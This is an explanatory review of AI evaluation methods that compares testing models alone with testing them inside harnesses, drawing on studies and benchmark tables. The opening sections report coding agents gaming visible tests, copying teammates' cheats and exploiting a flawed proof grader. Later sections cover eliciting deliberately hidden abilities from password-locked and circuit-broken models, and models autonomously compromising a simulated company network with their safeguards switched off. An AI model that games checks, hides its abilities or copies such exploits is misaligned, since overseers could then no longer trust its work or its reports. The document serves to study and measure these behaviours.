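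This comparison probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. The agents were working on different problems, and agents cheat more often on some problems than on others. A record without cheats is therefore more likely to come from a problem on which few agents would cheat anyway. Vaid avoided this difficulty in other experiments by writing the record in advance and giving it to a new agent. In those experiments, 44% of the gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheats, and 96% cheated when it contained one.

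The 44% cheating rate was much higher than the 7% for the same model working alone. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Even without a team, 30 of 68 agents cheated when the instructions included this sentence.

The label on a cheat also affected how often agents copied it. The share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68% when the record showed that an audit had reversed its acceptance. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat still cheated. The agents seem to have used the record both as a sign of what was allowed and as a source of working code, which was still there after a cheat was rejected.

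The effect varied by model. One accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was visible.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 other planted agents submitted honest code. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first of two problems, the overall share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds.

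The planted cheater didn't cause all of this. In the first round, at most six of the 191 live agents in each network, about 3%, could see the planted cheat, but agents who couldn't see it also cheated. Seeing honest teammates fail is a likely cause. In a further experiment by Vaid, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none did with an empty record. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules, so a cheating neighbour isn't always enough to make agents cheat.

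Other agents can also make a system safer. In teams where the record had no labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated despite warnings.

### Could a test of one agent have predicted the spread?

Vaid concludes that evaluating agents in isolation misses this kind of misalignment. This is true when the agent sees only its own task, but many of Vaid's experiments tested a single live agent with a prepared record, as the following rates for gpt-5.6-luna show.

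| What one agent sees | Share that cheat |
|---|---|
| The task and the rules | 7% |
| Also a sentence saying that passing code is accepted | 44% |
| Also one accepted cheat by a teammate | 96% |

An evaluator could obtain these figures without running any other agent. A teammate's cheating changes the context each agent works from. Feedback begins when the agent's own cheating enters the record and affects other agents.

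When Vaid's prepared record presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it appeared to come from a teammate. The effect also depended on the agent still being able to see the record. In one experiment, agents continued to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of those whose first record had contained an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

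Rates for single agents can also help to predict how cheating spreads. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied chains in which each agent uses k passing programs from the previous agent as examples. Let xₜ be the share of those programs that cheat. Let θ₁ be the chance that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat among its examples, and u₀ the chance that it solves the task honestly after seeing none. If cheats are rare and agents don't invent them on their own, about kxₜ of the agents see one, so

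xₜ₊₁ ≈ (kθ₁ / u₀) xₜ

Cheating grows if kθ₁ is larger than u₀ and dies out if it is smaller. With five examples (k = 5) and θ₁ = 6%, kθ₁ is 0.3. The share of cheats then falls by more than half at each step on tasks that agents solve honestly 80% of the time (u₀ = 0.8), but grows by half at each step on tasks they solve honestly only 20% of the time (u₀ = 0.2). As with the growing pair of equations, the growth occurs only in the chain, but we can calculate it from facts about one agent.

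The experimental results are broadly consistent with this explanation. Across all tasks, honest solutions tended to reduce the share of cheats. On tasks that a model solved honestly at most half the time, cheating persisted in several chains after the agent that introduced it had gone.

However, the calculation assumes that θ₁ stays the same, and in some chains it probably didn't. As agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro passed one kind of cheat along, justifications in the code became more frequent and more persuasive, and cheating became more common. An evaluator who had measured only the response to the original cheat would have underestimated the later spread.

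The choice of example also matters. Vaid's agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but those written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. Many of the prepared records contained code from a cheater in the earlier team experiment, so the more informative single-agent tests used material from a live run.

A model's behaviour with one kind of cheat may also not predict its behaviour with another. When Hu and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.7 ten programs that used a configuration file to make failed tests look like passes, it cheated in 85% of its own submissions, while GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1%. In Vaid's experiments, a newer Claude model never cheated, but newer OpenAI models often did. The two studies differed in the task and the cheat as well as the models.

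Finally, an evaluator can put an exploit in a prepared record only after someone has found it. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked together on 71 mathematical problems. After they had correctly solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the program that graded their proofs. The exploit spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted the exploit later under competitive pressure. An evaluator who knew of the flaw could have shown the exploit to a single agent and asked what it would do next, but its first answer might have been to refuse.

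## The case for testing the model by itself

Vaid chose what each agent would read before it started work. A developer who releases a model leaves most of these choices to other people. The main reason to test the model by itself is that it is the only part all the resulting systems share, and the part the developer can still change or withhold.

### One model in many systems

Nobody could test every system that a model might become part of. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analysed 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, covering 111 models and 65 harness families. The runs cover about 2% of the 7,215 possible pairings, and 93 of the models appear in only one harness. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) give $350 to $500 as the average cost of one run. Testing every pairing would therefore cost at least $2.5 million for this benchmark alone, and the results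 would still leave out any harness built later.

The argument is strongest for models with published weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it if a new harness makes it dangerous, but nobody can recall weights that other people have downloaded. A developer deciding whether to publish weights therefore has to consider harnesses that don't exist yet.

However, a model-alone test doesn't cover those harnesses either. It tests the model in one more setting, with very little harness, and any conclusion about the other settings is a forecast. The harness can affect even a model's answers to fixed questions. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, asked models whether an agent should carry out a proposed action, block it or defer it. GLM-5.2 was right in 97.7% of cases when it ran in ZCode, the harness associated with it, and in 77.9% when it ran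 in a general-purpose one. The developer needs a conclusion about the model, but tests in several good harnesses may support that conclusion better than a test without tools.

Developers can also train a model on a harness's runs, so that a later test of the model alone detects some of the harness's benefit. Gai and colleagues found that this training often falls short when the model stays the same size.

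### Cost and repetition

Fixed questions are far cheaper to run than agent tasks. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) reports that with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one task costs about $1.19 on SWE-bench Verified and $0.38 on GAIA, while one question costs less than two cents on 16 of the 19 question benchmarks used. At that price, a developer can test many intermediate versions of a model during training and repeat each question often enough to average out luck.

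Testing the model by itself also keeps the questions the same from one run to the next. An agent that searches the live web may find that a page has changed or disappeared since the last run, and *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that this can look like a failure of the model. Its framework can replace live pages with saved copies, which makes it easier to repeat tests that include the model's tools and environment.

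Coupled tests can also be made cheaper by using fewer tasks. Bulut simulated a test that picks each task to match the current estimate of the agent's ability, as some school exams do. With 25 tasks instead of 500, it estimated an agent's full score to within 3.2 percentage points on average. The method needs earlier runs to establish how difficult each task is, so it can test a new agent only on a benchmark that already has such runs.

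### Knowledge and its uses

Some hazards don't require the model to use tools. If a model can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, an evaluator can find out by asking, as long as the model doesn't refuse. Giving the model a web browser would make the result harder to interpret, because the answer might come from a website rather than the model's weights. Questioning the model without tools is therefore a good way to check whether a developer has removed dangerous knowledge from it.

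Tests of the model by itself are a worse way to find out whether it would help someone build a weapon. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that information about creating pathogens is already on the internet. The hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. A model could help with those steps too, but most of the questions involved would be about ordinary biology, and a model that refused them all would be useless to biologists.

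### Is safety a property of the model?

The pathogen example is part of Narayanan and Kapoor's broader argument that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying how and where people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful attachment or website. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a file. The text is harmless in itself, and the model that writes it has no access to the file. To avoid ever helping a phisher, the model would have to refuse to write all emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead rely on defences outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

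Their exceptions are outputs that are a problem however they are used, such as sexual images of children and memorised copyrighted text. They first included intimate images made without consent, but removed this example because a model can't determine whether the person consented. A developer may still choose to block all nude images, since that restricts users much less than a ban on emails would. The essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor say its argument applies less strongly to problems such as bias, accidents and reward hacking.

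Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its deployment, so blanket statements that exclude either are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to behave safely is not useless.

Both sides are mostly discussing where to put safeguards, not where to test. Whether an email is part of a phishing attack depends on the attachment, but an evaluator can measure how persuasive a model's emails are without one. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to look for new abilities that attackers could use. One of their examples is an AI system that gathers personal information from social media, writes the phishing email, takes over the account, steals data and hides its tracks. Finding out whether a system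 can do all of that requires testing the model together with its tools and environment. But if a developer's safeguard is a change to the weights, it makes sense to test the model by itself before and after the change.

### Forecasting agent scores from fixed questions

Song and colleagues tested whether fixed questions could replace expensive agent benchmarks. From a pool of about 60,000 questions, they selected 100 for each agent benchmark, mainly those that best tracked the agent scores of a group of models. They then fitted a formula to predict the score of a model they had left out, and repeated this for each of 14 models. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means the forecast put the models in exactly the right order, and 0 means no relation.

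| Agent benchmark | Average error in points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (bug reports with images) | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing tests that expose a bug) | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

These forecasts are good given their cost, but the ones for SWE-bench Verified have the smallest error and the lowest rank correlation. The 14 models probably had similar scores on it, in which case guessing the average would also have given a small error. All the agent scores came from one harness, OpenHands, so the study doesn't show that the same questions would predict performance in another harness.

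SWE-bench Verified contains only text, yet 65 of the 100 questions selected for it test image understanding. These questions seem to work because they separate strong models from weak ones, not because repairing software requires understanding images. The pattern might not hold for a model trained specifically for agent tasks, and Song and colleagues warn that errors may be larger for models unlike those they used.

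Such indirect forecasts are possible because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. This partly reflects the mix of old and new models, since a model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any test. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single factor accounts for about half of the variance in scores. A second, much weaker factor separates agent tasks from vision and advanced mathematics, and Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it. This factor was only borderline significant, but a general score would underestimate how well models that score high on it do as agents. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the general factor's share in a set of five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77% by 2024,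 as models came to rely more on tools.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one capability score and uses it to predict METR's time horizons, the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate. The score explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. The unexplained 15% can still leave large errors. If models' time horizons typically differed from the average by a factor of ten, the predictions would typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.4. Some of the 38 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, also test agents, so the predictions were not based on fixed questions alone.

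Whole benchmarks can be poor predictors of agent performance even when their subject seems relevant. *APTBench* (2025) found weak, mostly negative correlations between scores on general knowledge, coding and mathematics and scores on agent benchmarks. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that ten models' scores on long-document questions had little relation to their performance in coding or using tools, although agents also have to handle long contexts. These results are compatible with those of Song and colleagues, because they picked individual questions for their predictive value.

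### A forecast for January 2026

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published in early 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues made predictions that we can now check. They predicted a model's Elo rating from its release date, then its benchmark score from that rating. Elo ratings come from people choosing between two models' answers. On past data, the typical error for leading models was 9.5 points, but the benchmarks in that test all consisted of questions rather than agent tasks.

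For January 2026 they predicted 54% on SWE-bench Verified in a simple harness and 87% in the best one. The first figure was much too low. Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, scored more than 76% in the very simple mini-SWE-agent harness. The second figure looks too high, since the best of the public runs that Bulut analysed, which go up to September 2026, scored 79.2%. (Developers may have had better results that they didn't submit.)

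The forecast seems to have been wrong because of its assumption about harnesses. When Pimpale and colleagues made it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in their simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one. They expected a similar gap to persist, but it had almost closed by the time of Opus 4.5. They had warned that new reasoning models might make their predictions too low.

### Forecasting from other harnesses

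Scores from one harness predict scores in another fairly well. Ge and colleagues treat an agent's ability as the sum of two numbers, one for the model and one for the harness. The probability of success on a task is then

P = σ(θₘ + θₛ − β)

where θₘ is the model's ability, θₛ the harness's and β the difficulty of the task. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Bulut added an interaction effect and predicted runs that the calculation had left out.

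| What other runs included | SWE-bench Verified, average error in points | Terminal-Bench 2.0, average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| The model and the harness, but not together | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| Only one of them | 11.2 | 10.9 |
| Neither | 11.7 | 19.6 |

(The Terminal-Bench figure in the first row also covers some pairings that appeared in other runs.) Averaging the same model's scores in other harnesses gave errors of 7.2 and 4.9 points, so knowing which harness would be used next added little to the accuracy of the forecasts. This is good evidence that much of an agent's performance carries over between the harnesses people ordinarily use, and it suggests that evaluators may not need to test all 7,215 pairings. But the forecasts are based on tests of models in harnesses, so they support testing a model in a few harnesses instead of all of them, not testing it without tools.

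### Knowing what to do and doing it

Lin and colleagues provide some of the strongest evidence against relying on fixed questions. They asked models to judge proposed actions and also to carry out tasks, such as refunding a duplicate charge and notifying the customer. The agent first had to establish the relevant facts, for instance that the charge really was a duplicate. The table gives each model's success rates in its associated harness.

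| Model | Judging a proposed action | Carrying out one action | Carrying out a chain of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7% | 60.3% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.5% | 52.7% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96.5% | 61.1% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.9% | 58.8% | 59.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.7% | 32.1% | 12.1% |

The drop from the first column to the others exaggerates the difference, because the cases were not the same and an agent failed a whole task if it missed one required check. The models' ranking is more informative. GLM-5.2 tied for first place at judging actions but came last by a wide margin at carrying them out. Most failures happened because an agent stopped investigating too soon or acted before it had the evidence. Once agents had the evidence, they usually carried out a single action correctly. A question that asks only for a verdict doesn't test whether the agent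 will gather that evidence.

Safety is probably harder to forecast than ability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared scores on agent-safety benchmarks and general capability across 18 models and found a median correlation of 0.22. A good result on one safety test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

### What success and failure prove

*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out that a test can confirm that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. One success in a fair setting is enough to confirm the ability, provided it wasn't luck and the harness didn't supply the answer. A failure might only mean that the prompt was confusing or a tool was broken.

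The size of this asymmetry depends on how good the test is. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can break into a certain kind of network. If the model has the ability, the harness will bring it out 30% of the time. If it doesn't, a flaw in the test will let it pass 1% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the model has the ability rises to

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.01) ≈ 97%

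After a failure, it falls only to

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.99) ≈ 41%

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability, and the harness would bring out that ability 90% of the time. A failure would then lower the chance to about 9%. A failure can therefore be reassuring, but only if the evaluator has reason to think the test would have revealed the ability.

Testing a model with its tools can also underestimate it, because a poor harness can hide an ability as easily as a lack of tools can. Zhu and colleagues ran several benchmarks in a shared harness and compared the results with scores from the original harnesses. On a simulated customer-service test for a shop, GPT-4o fell from 61.2% to 28.7%, while the older GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 20.0% to 55.7%. After reading the transcripts, they suggested that GPT-4o's longer outputs delayed its tool calls or broke the required format. Either harness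 alone would have badly underestimated one of the two models, so each model's higher score is the better guide to what it can do.

### Fine-tuning as an upper estimate

An evaluator who can't try every harness could instead try to find the model's limit by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further, usually on a small set of examples. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, includes fine-tuning among the methods for estimating what a motivated attacker could get from a model with comparable effort.

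*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) examined models after training to remove their hazardous biological knowledge. Fine-tuning was especially effective at restoring that knowledge, so a prompt-only test could have given false reassurance. The result is directly relevant to models with public weights, because an attacker can do the same fine-tuning. For a model that users can reach only through prompts, it is a rougher guide to what some undiscovered prompt might bring out.

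*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes prompt-only tests as giving a lower bound on ability, and cites an argument that changing the weights or internal states gives something closer to an upper bound. But fine-tuning can also miss hidden abilities. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared methods for recovering abilities that had been deliberately suppressed in versions of the Mistral model. Password-locked models perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. In circuit-broken models, training has disrupted the internal states that the ability depends on. The table shows the accuracy each method recovered.

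| Test model | Five examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning, better of two methods | Altering selected attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.8% | 39.2% | 52.3% |
| Password-locked, instruction-trained | 51.4% | 21.5% | 51.6% |
| Circuit-broken, base | 26.8% | 58.4% | 57.1% |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-trained | 28.1% | 34.0% | 39.2% |

On the two password-locked models, five examples in the prompt recovered far more capability than fine-tuning did, but on the circuit-broken base model, fine-tuning recovered more. An evaluator who assumed that fine-tuning reveals the most a model can do would have underestimated both password-locked models.

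Fine-tuning can also lead an evaluator to overestimate what a model could already do, because the extra training may teach it a new skill. This matters when the evaluator wants to know what users can get from a closed model, but much less when the weights are published, since an attacker can then teach the model the same skill.

Working with a model's internal states avoids some of these problems. Reference grafting changes those states while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. It matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions in eleven password-locked models, and a change worked out on one dataset also recovered hidden ability on another. These results suggest that working with internal states can reveal abilities an ordinary prompt would miss. However, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform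 because of goals they developed. Its investigators also tried several promising internal methods only after learning which models were hiding abilities.

A harness can add search, memory and repeated attempts, so the configured system could exceed even a perfect estimate of the model's own limit. A cautious evaluator of an open-weight model would therefore fine-tune it and then run it in a good harness. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the result can always be improved further, so there is no clear point at which to stop. It considers a rule that evaluators put in more effort than an attacker probably would, but thinks this is likely too conservative and leaves the right amount of effort an open question.

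## How to test a model together with its surroundings

The right harness, environment and amount of effort for a test depend on what the evaluator wants to find out. A buyer comparing two models, a government estimating what an attacker could do, and a company about to launch a product each need a different set-up, even if they are testing the same model.

### Matching the harness to the question

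Evaluators can use the same four scores to answer different questions, as Kapoor and colleagues' results on live websites show. GPT-5 scored higher in SeeAct (42.3%) than in Browser-Use (32.0%), while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher in Browser-Use (38.3%) than in SeeAct (28.3%).

| Question | Harness | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which model does better under identical conditions? | One common harness | GPT-5 by 14 points in SeeAct, Claude by 6 in Browser-Use |
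| How far does a score depend on the harness? | Several harnesses | By about 10 points for each model |
| What could a capable user get from the model? | The best one available for each model | At least 42% with GPT-5 and 38% with Claude |
| How well will a product built on Browser-Use work? | The product's own | 32% with GPT-5, 38% with Claude |

A company that has already built its product on Browser-Use should choose Claude, even though GPT-5 has the highest score of the four. An evaluator worried about misuse should look at each model's best score, because an attacker will use whichever harness works best.

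The best score an evaluator finds is a minimum for what the model can do, since somebody may build a better harness. Suppose a model's scores in different harnesses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the best of three harnesses would then score about 4 points above the mean, the best of ten about 8 and the best of a hundred about 13. Each extra harness adds less, but an evaluator who tries three can still fall well short of what a large community of users will find. Engineers who deliberately improve a harness may do better than this calculation suggests.

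Estimating risk requires testing a model both with and without its safeguards. Evaluators usually switch safeguards off to estimate what a capable attacker could do, because otherwise the test mostly measures refusals, but they need safeguards on to learn what will happen in use. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The public version of Astra is therefore much less useful to an attacker than a test without safeguards would suggest, although some requests still get through.

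### A common harness and its bias

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* that anyone comparing models should hold the harness and environment fixed, just as engineers using a wind tunnel keep the air density, temperature and speed constant so that only the wing varies. Existing harnesses differ in ways largely unrelated to the model. One gives the model about 200 words of instructions and another about 2,000. If a model misplaces a comma in a tool call, one harness records a failure, while another repairs the call and continues. One cloud provider's content filter may reject a prompt that another provider would pass to the same model.

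Their argument applies only to comparing models, and they want companies to keep improving the harnesses in their own products. They advise against using a product such as Claude Code or Codex as the common harness, because rival models would then run in software designed around another company's model.

A harness that belongs to no developer can still suit some models better than others. If we split scores into model, harness and interaction effects, the difference between models A and B in harness h is

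(model effect of A − model effect of B) + (interaction of A with h − interaction of B with h)

Testing two models in the same harness cancels the harness effect but leaves the interaction effects, which arise when a harness suits one model better than the other. Zhu and colleagues found large interaction effects in the UniACE study, which used a simulated customer-service test for a telecoms company. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 96.2% in the original harness to 85.1% in theirs, while GPT-4.1-mini rose from 48.9% to 69.3%. DeepSeek's lead shrank from 47 points to 16, even though both models used the same harness in each comparison.

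Evaluators can make a comparison repeatable by settling each design choice and applying it identically to every model. Zhu, Sun and colleagues say this is enough, but it doesn't make the comparison fair. Evaluators can reduce the bias by running the models in two or three common harnesses and checking whether the ranking holds. They can also keep the tasks, tools and budgets the same but let each model call tools in the format it learned in training. This makes the test less uniform but avoids penalising a model for its formatting.

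A poor harness can also make a model look safer than it is. When Zhu and colleagues moved a safety benchmark into UniACE, the share of safe interactions fell by about 10 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B, to 21.0%, and by about 14 for Qwen2.5 72B, to 22.9%. The transcripts suggest that UniACE carried out more of the models' actions, including unsafe ones that the original harness had failed to process. Before trusting a good safety score, an evaluator should check that the agent can complete harmless tasks with the same tools.

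### What to disclose

Evaluators who can't agree on a standard harness can still describe the one they used. Readers need to know the versions of the model and harness, the instructions, the tools, how the harness handles memory and retries, the limits on time and tokens, and whether safeguards were on. They also need to know how many runs there were and how the evaluators treated crashed runs. Reporting these details takes far less work than maintaining a shared framework, and it lets readers see which of the questions in the table they can use a score to answer.

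Zhu, Sun and colleagues would number the versions of the standard itself, as the hardware benchmark MLPerf does. Each score would include the version number used, and nobody would directly compare scores from different versions. Maintainers could then improve the harness without making old and new results look comparable.

Full public disclosure isn't always wise, because a harness that brings out a dangerous ability could help an attacker. The EU Code addresses this by requiring developers to tell the regulator more than they tell the public. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers must tell the European Commission's AI Office how they elicited the model and send it at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They publish only a summary, and only if needed to assess or reduce the risk.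 They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A regulator may therefore be able to interpret a score that outside researchers can't.

### Live websites and saved pages

Evaluators have to make the same kind of choice about the environment. Zhu and colleagues ran two web-research benchmarks in UniACE, first on the live web and then on saved copies of the pages.

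| Benchmark and model | Live web | Saved pages |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5% | 59.0% |
| Web search, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| Research, Llama 3.1 70B | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| Research, GPT-4o-mini | 30.6% | 68.3% |

On the live web, some pages had disappeared, some sites blocked automated visitors, and others returned so much advertising that it used up the agent's token budget. The saved pages removed these obstacles. They also made the task easier by giving the agents less irrelevant material to search through, because the researchers had collected the pages from the benchmarks' own reference sources and checked them by hand.

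Saved pages are better for comparing how well models use evidence, because every model can reach the same evidence on any day. If the goal is to forecast how a research product will perform, the live web is the better test, because users will run into the same blocked and missing pages. Gemini led Qwen by 46.5 points on the live web but by only 19.5 on saved pages, which suggests that much of its advantage came from handling the live web better.

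Zhu, Sun and colleagues accept that a controlled environment is less realistic. They compare it to a written exam, and say that a candidate who fails the exam is unlikely to succeed in practice. That claim is too strong for AI agents, because a model can fail in one harness and succeed in another.

### Users and defenders

Many agent benchmarks use another AI model to play the customer. This is cheap and quick to repeat, but the simulated customer may be more patient or consistent than real customers. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends including different kinds of user, vague and explicit requests, and harmless and malicious inputs. It also advises checking synthetic test data against records of real use.

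Some risks depend more on what a person can do with a model than on what the model can do as an agent. If the worry is that a model would help a novice carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure, the evaluator can compare people who have the model with people who don't. The EU Code lists these "human uplift studies" among its examples of evaluation methods. They test the model together with a human who carries out the task, so they can measure how much the model helps people, which neither a quiz nor a test of an autonomous agent can do.

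For cyber tests, much depends on whether anyone is defending the network. The UK's AI Security Institute used to rely on public hacking puzzles. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the puzzles were too simple and poorly represented how defenders monitor a network. The institute therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with realistic layouts, several operating systems and defensive software.

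A network with defensive software may still lack a defender who responds to attacks. When the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers succeeded between 0% and 55% of the time against an automated defender that closed ports and changed rules during the attack. The company was promoting its own defensive technology, so this is weak evidence about the size of the effect. But a defender who reacts plausibly matters, because a plan that works on an unchanging network may fail once the network changes.

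An evaluator can also test a model on a copy of a real system. Over two weeks, the AI Security Institute had several models search a staging version of its own research platform for configuration mistakes, and the models found several real problems. A staging copy has the accidental complexity of a real system, which is hard to invent, and mistakes made there do less damage than they would in the live system.

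### Time and compute

Every coupled test needs a limit on steps, tokens, money or hours, and that limit affects the result. The institute gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its cyber ranges, and the model's performance was still improving at that point. A failure at the limit would therefore be weak evidence of what the model could do with twice as many tokens. Evaluators can report scores at several limits, for example 10, 30 and 100 million tokens. A higher limit probably won't change the conclusion if the score has levelled off, but a score that is still rising depends as much on the limit as on the model.

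Test results can also depend on how many attempts a model gets. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several generations of language models on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum. On tasks with a natural end point, most models did about equally well on their first try, but newer models improved much more on later tries, after seeing what had gone wrong. A test with one attempt would have missed most of the progress between generations. However, later attempts are a good guide to real use only if failure does little harm. In the balancing tests, the researchers reset the simulation between attempts, whereas a real robot that falls over may break.

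### A simulator that waits for the model

In their main experiments, Berman and colleagues connected language models to simulated legged robots and a robotic arm. They also used a real four-legged robot. In some tests, the model set the forces in the joints directly. In others, it wrote a control program, trained a controller or gave commands such as "forward" to a ready-made controller that handled the walking.

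Controlling a legged robot's joints in real time requires a command about every 12 milliseconds. The models could produce only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, and the robot would have fallen before the first one arrived. The researchers therefore paused the simulator whenever the model was working.

This makes the test an estimate of the best case instead of present performance. It shows whether the model can choose suitable forces when it has as long as it needs, which helps predict what faster models might do. It doesn't show that the model could control a real robot this way today. Even with the pauses, models did poorly at direct control. Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the four-legged robot balanced but couldn't make it stand up, and no model got the humanoid robot to stand up by any method tested.

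The effect of the pause depends on the rest of the system. A robotic arm bolted to a table won't fall over while the model is working, so its paused results are closer to what would happen in reality. The best model completed 5.5% of the kitchen tasks when it controlled the arm directly. A model that writes a control program largely avoids the delay, because the program reads the sensors and sends the commands by itself. Several models wrote programs that balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, about as long as the test lasted. An evaluator who tested only direct control in real time would have concluded that language models were too slow to balance a robot, and would have missed that they could write a program to do it.

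Berman and colleagues conclude that a model's score depends as much on the robot's body and the control method as on the model. GPT-5.4, for example, was the only model that consistently trained a competent controller for a new pinball-like game, although it did relatively badly with the other control methods. A safety evaluator who wants to know what a model could do with a robot therefore has to try several control methods.

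### A hardened network with nobody watching

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported results from Zero Energy, its most difficult cyber range, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than the institute's earlier ranges and, unlike them, contains no weakness planted for the model to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the following figures.

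| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. No human helped the models during the attack.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about this set-up. If the true success rate were below 78%, there would be less than a 5% chance of such a result. More runs would narrow the range of plausible success rates but would not show how the models would do under other conditions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that limit what the test can show.

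The range had automatic security controls, but no security team watched and responded. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access after someone noticed them or do real damage to a live network. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but in effect they started as intruders already inside the network. The runs show that the models could reach full success from that position, but not that they could have gained it themselves. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

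Other conditions could have made the task harder or easier. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up. The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways to break in but also less to search. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't apply to the public versions.

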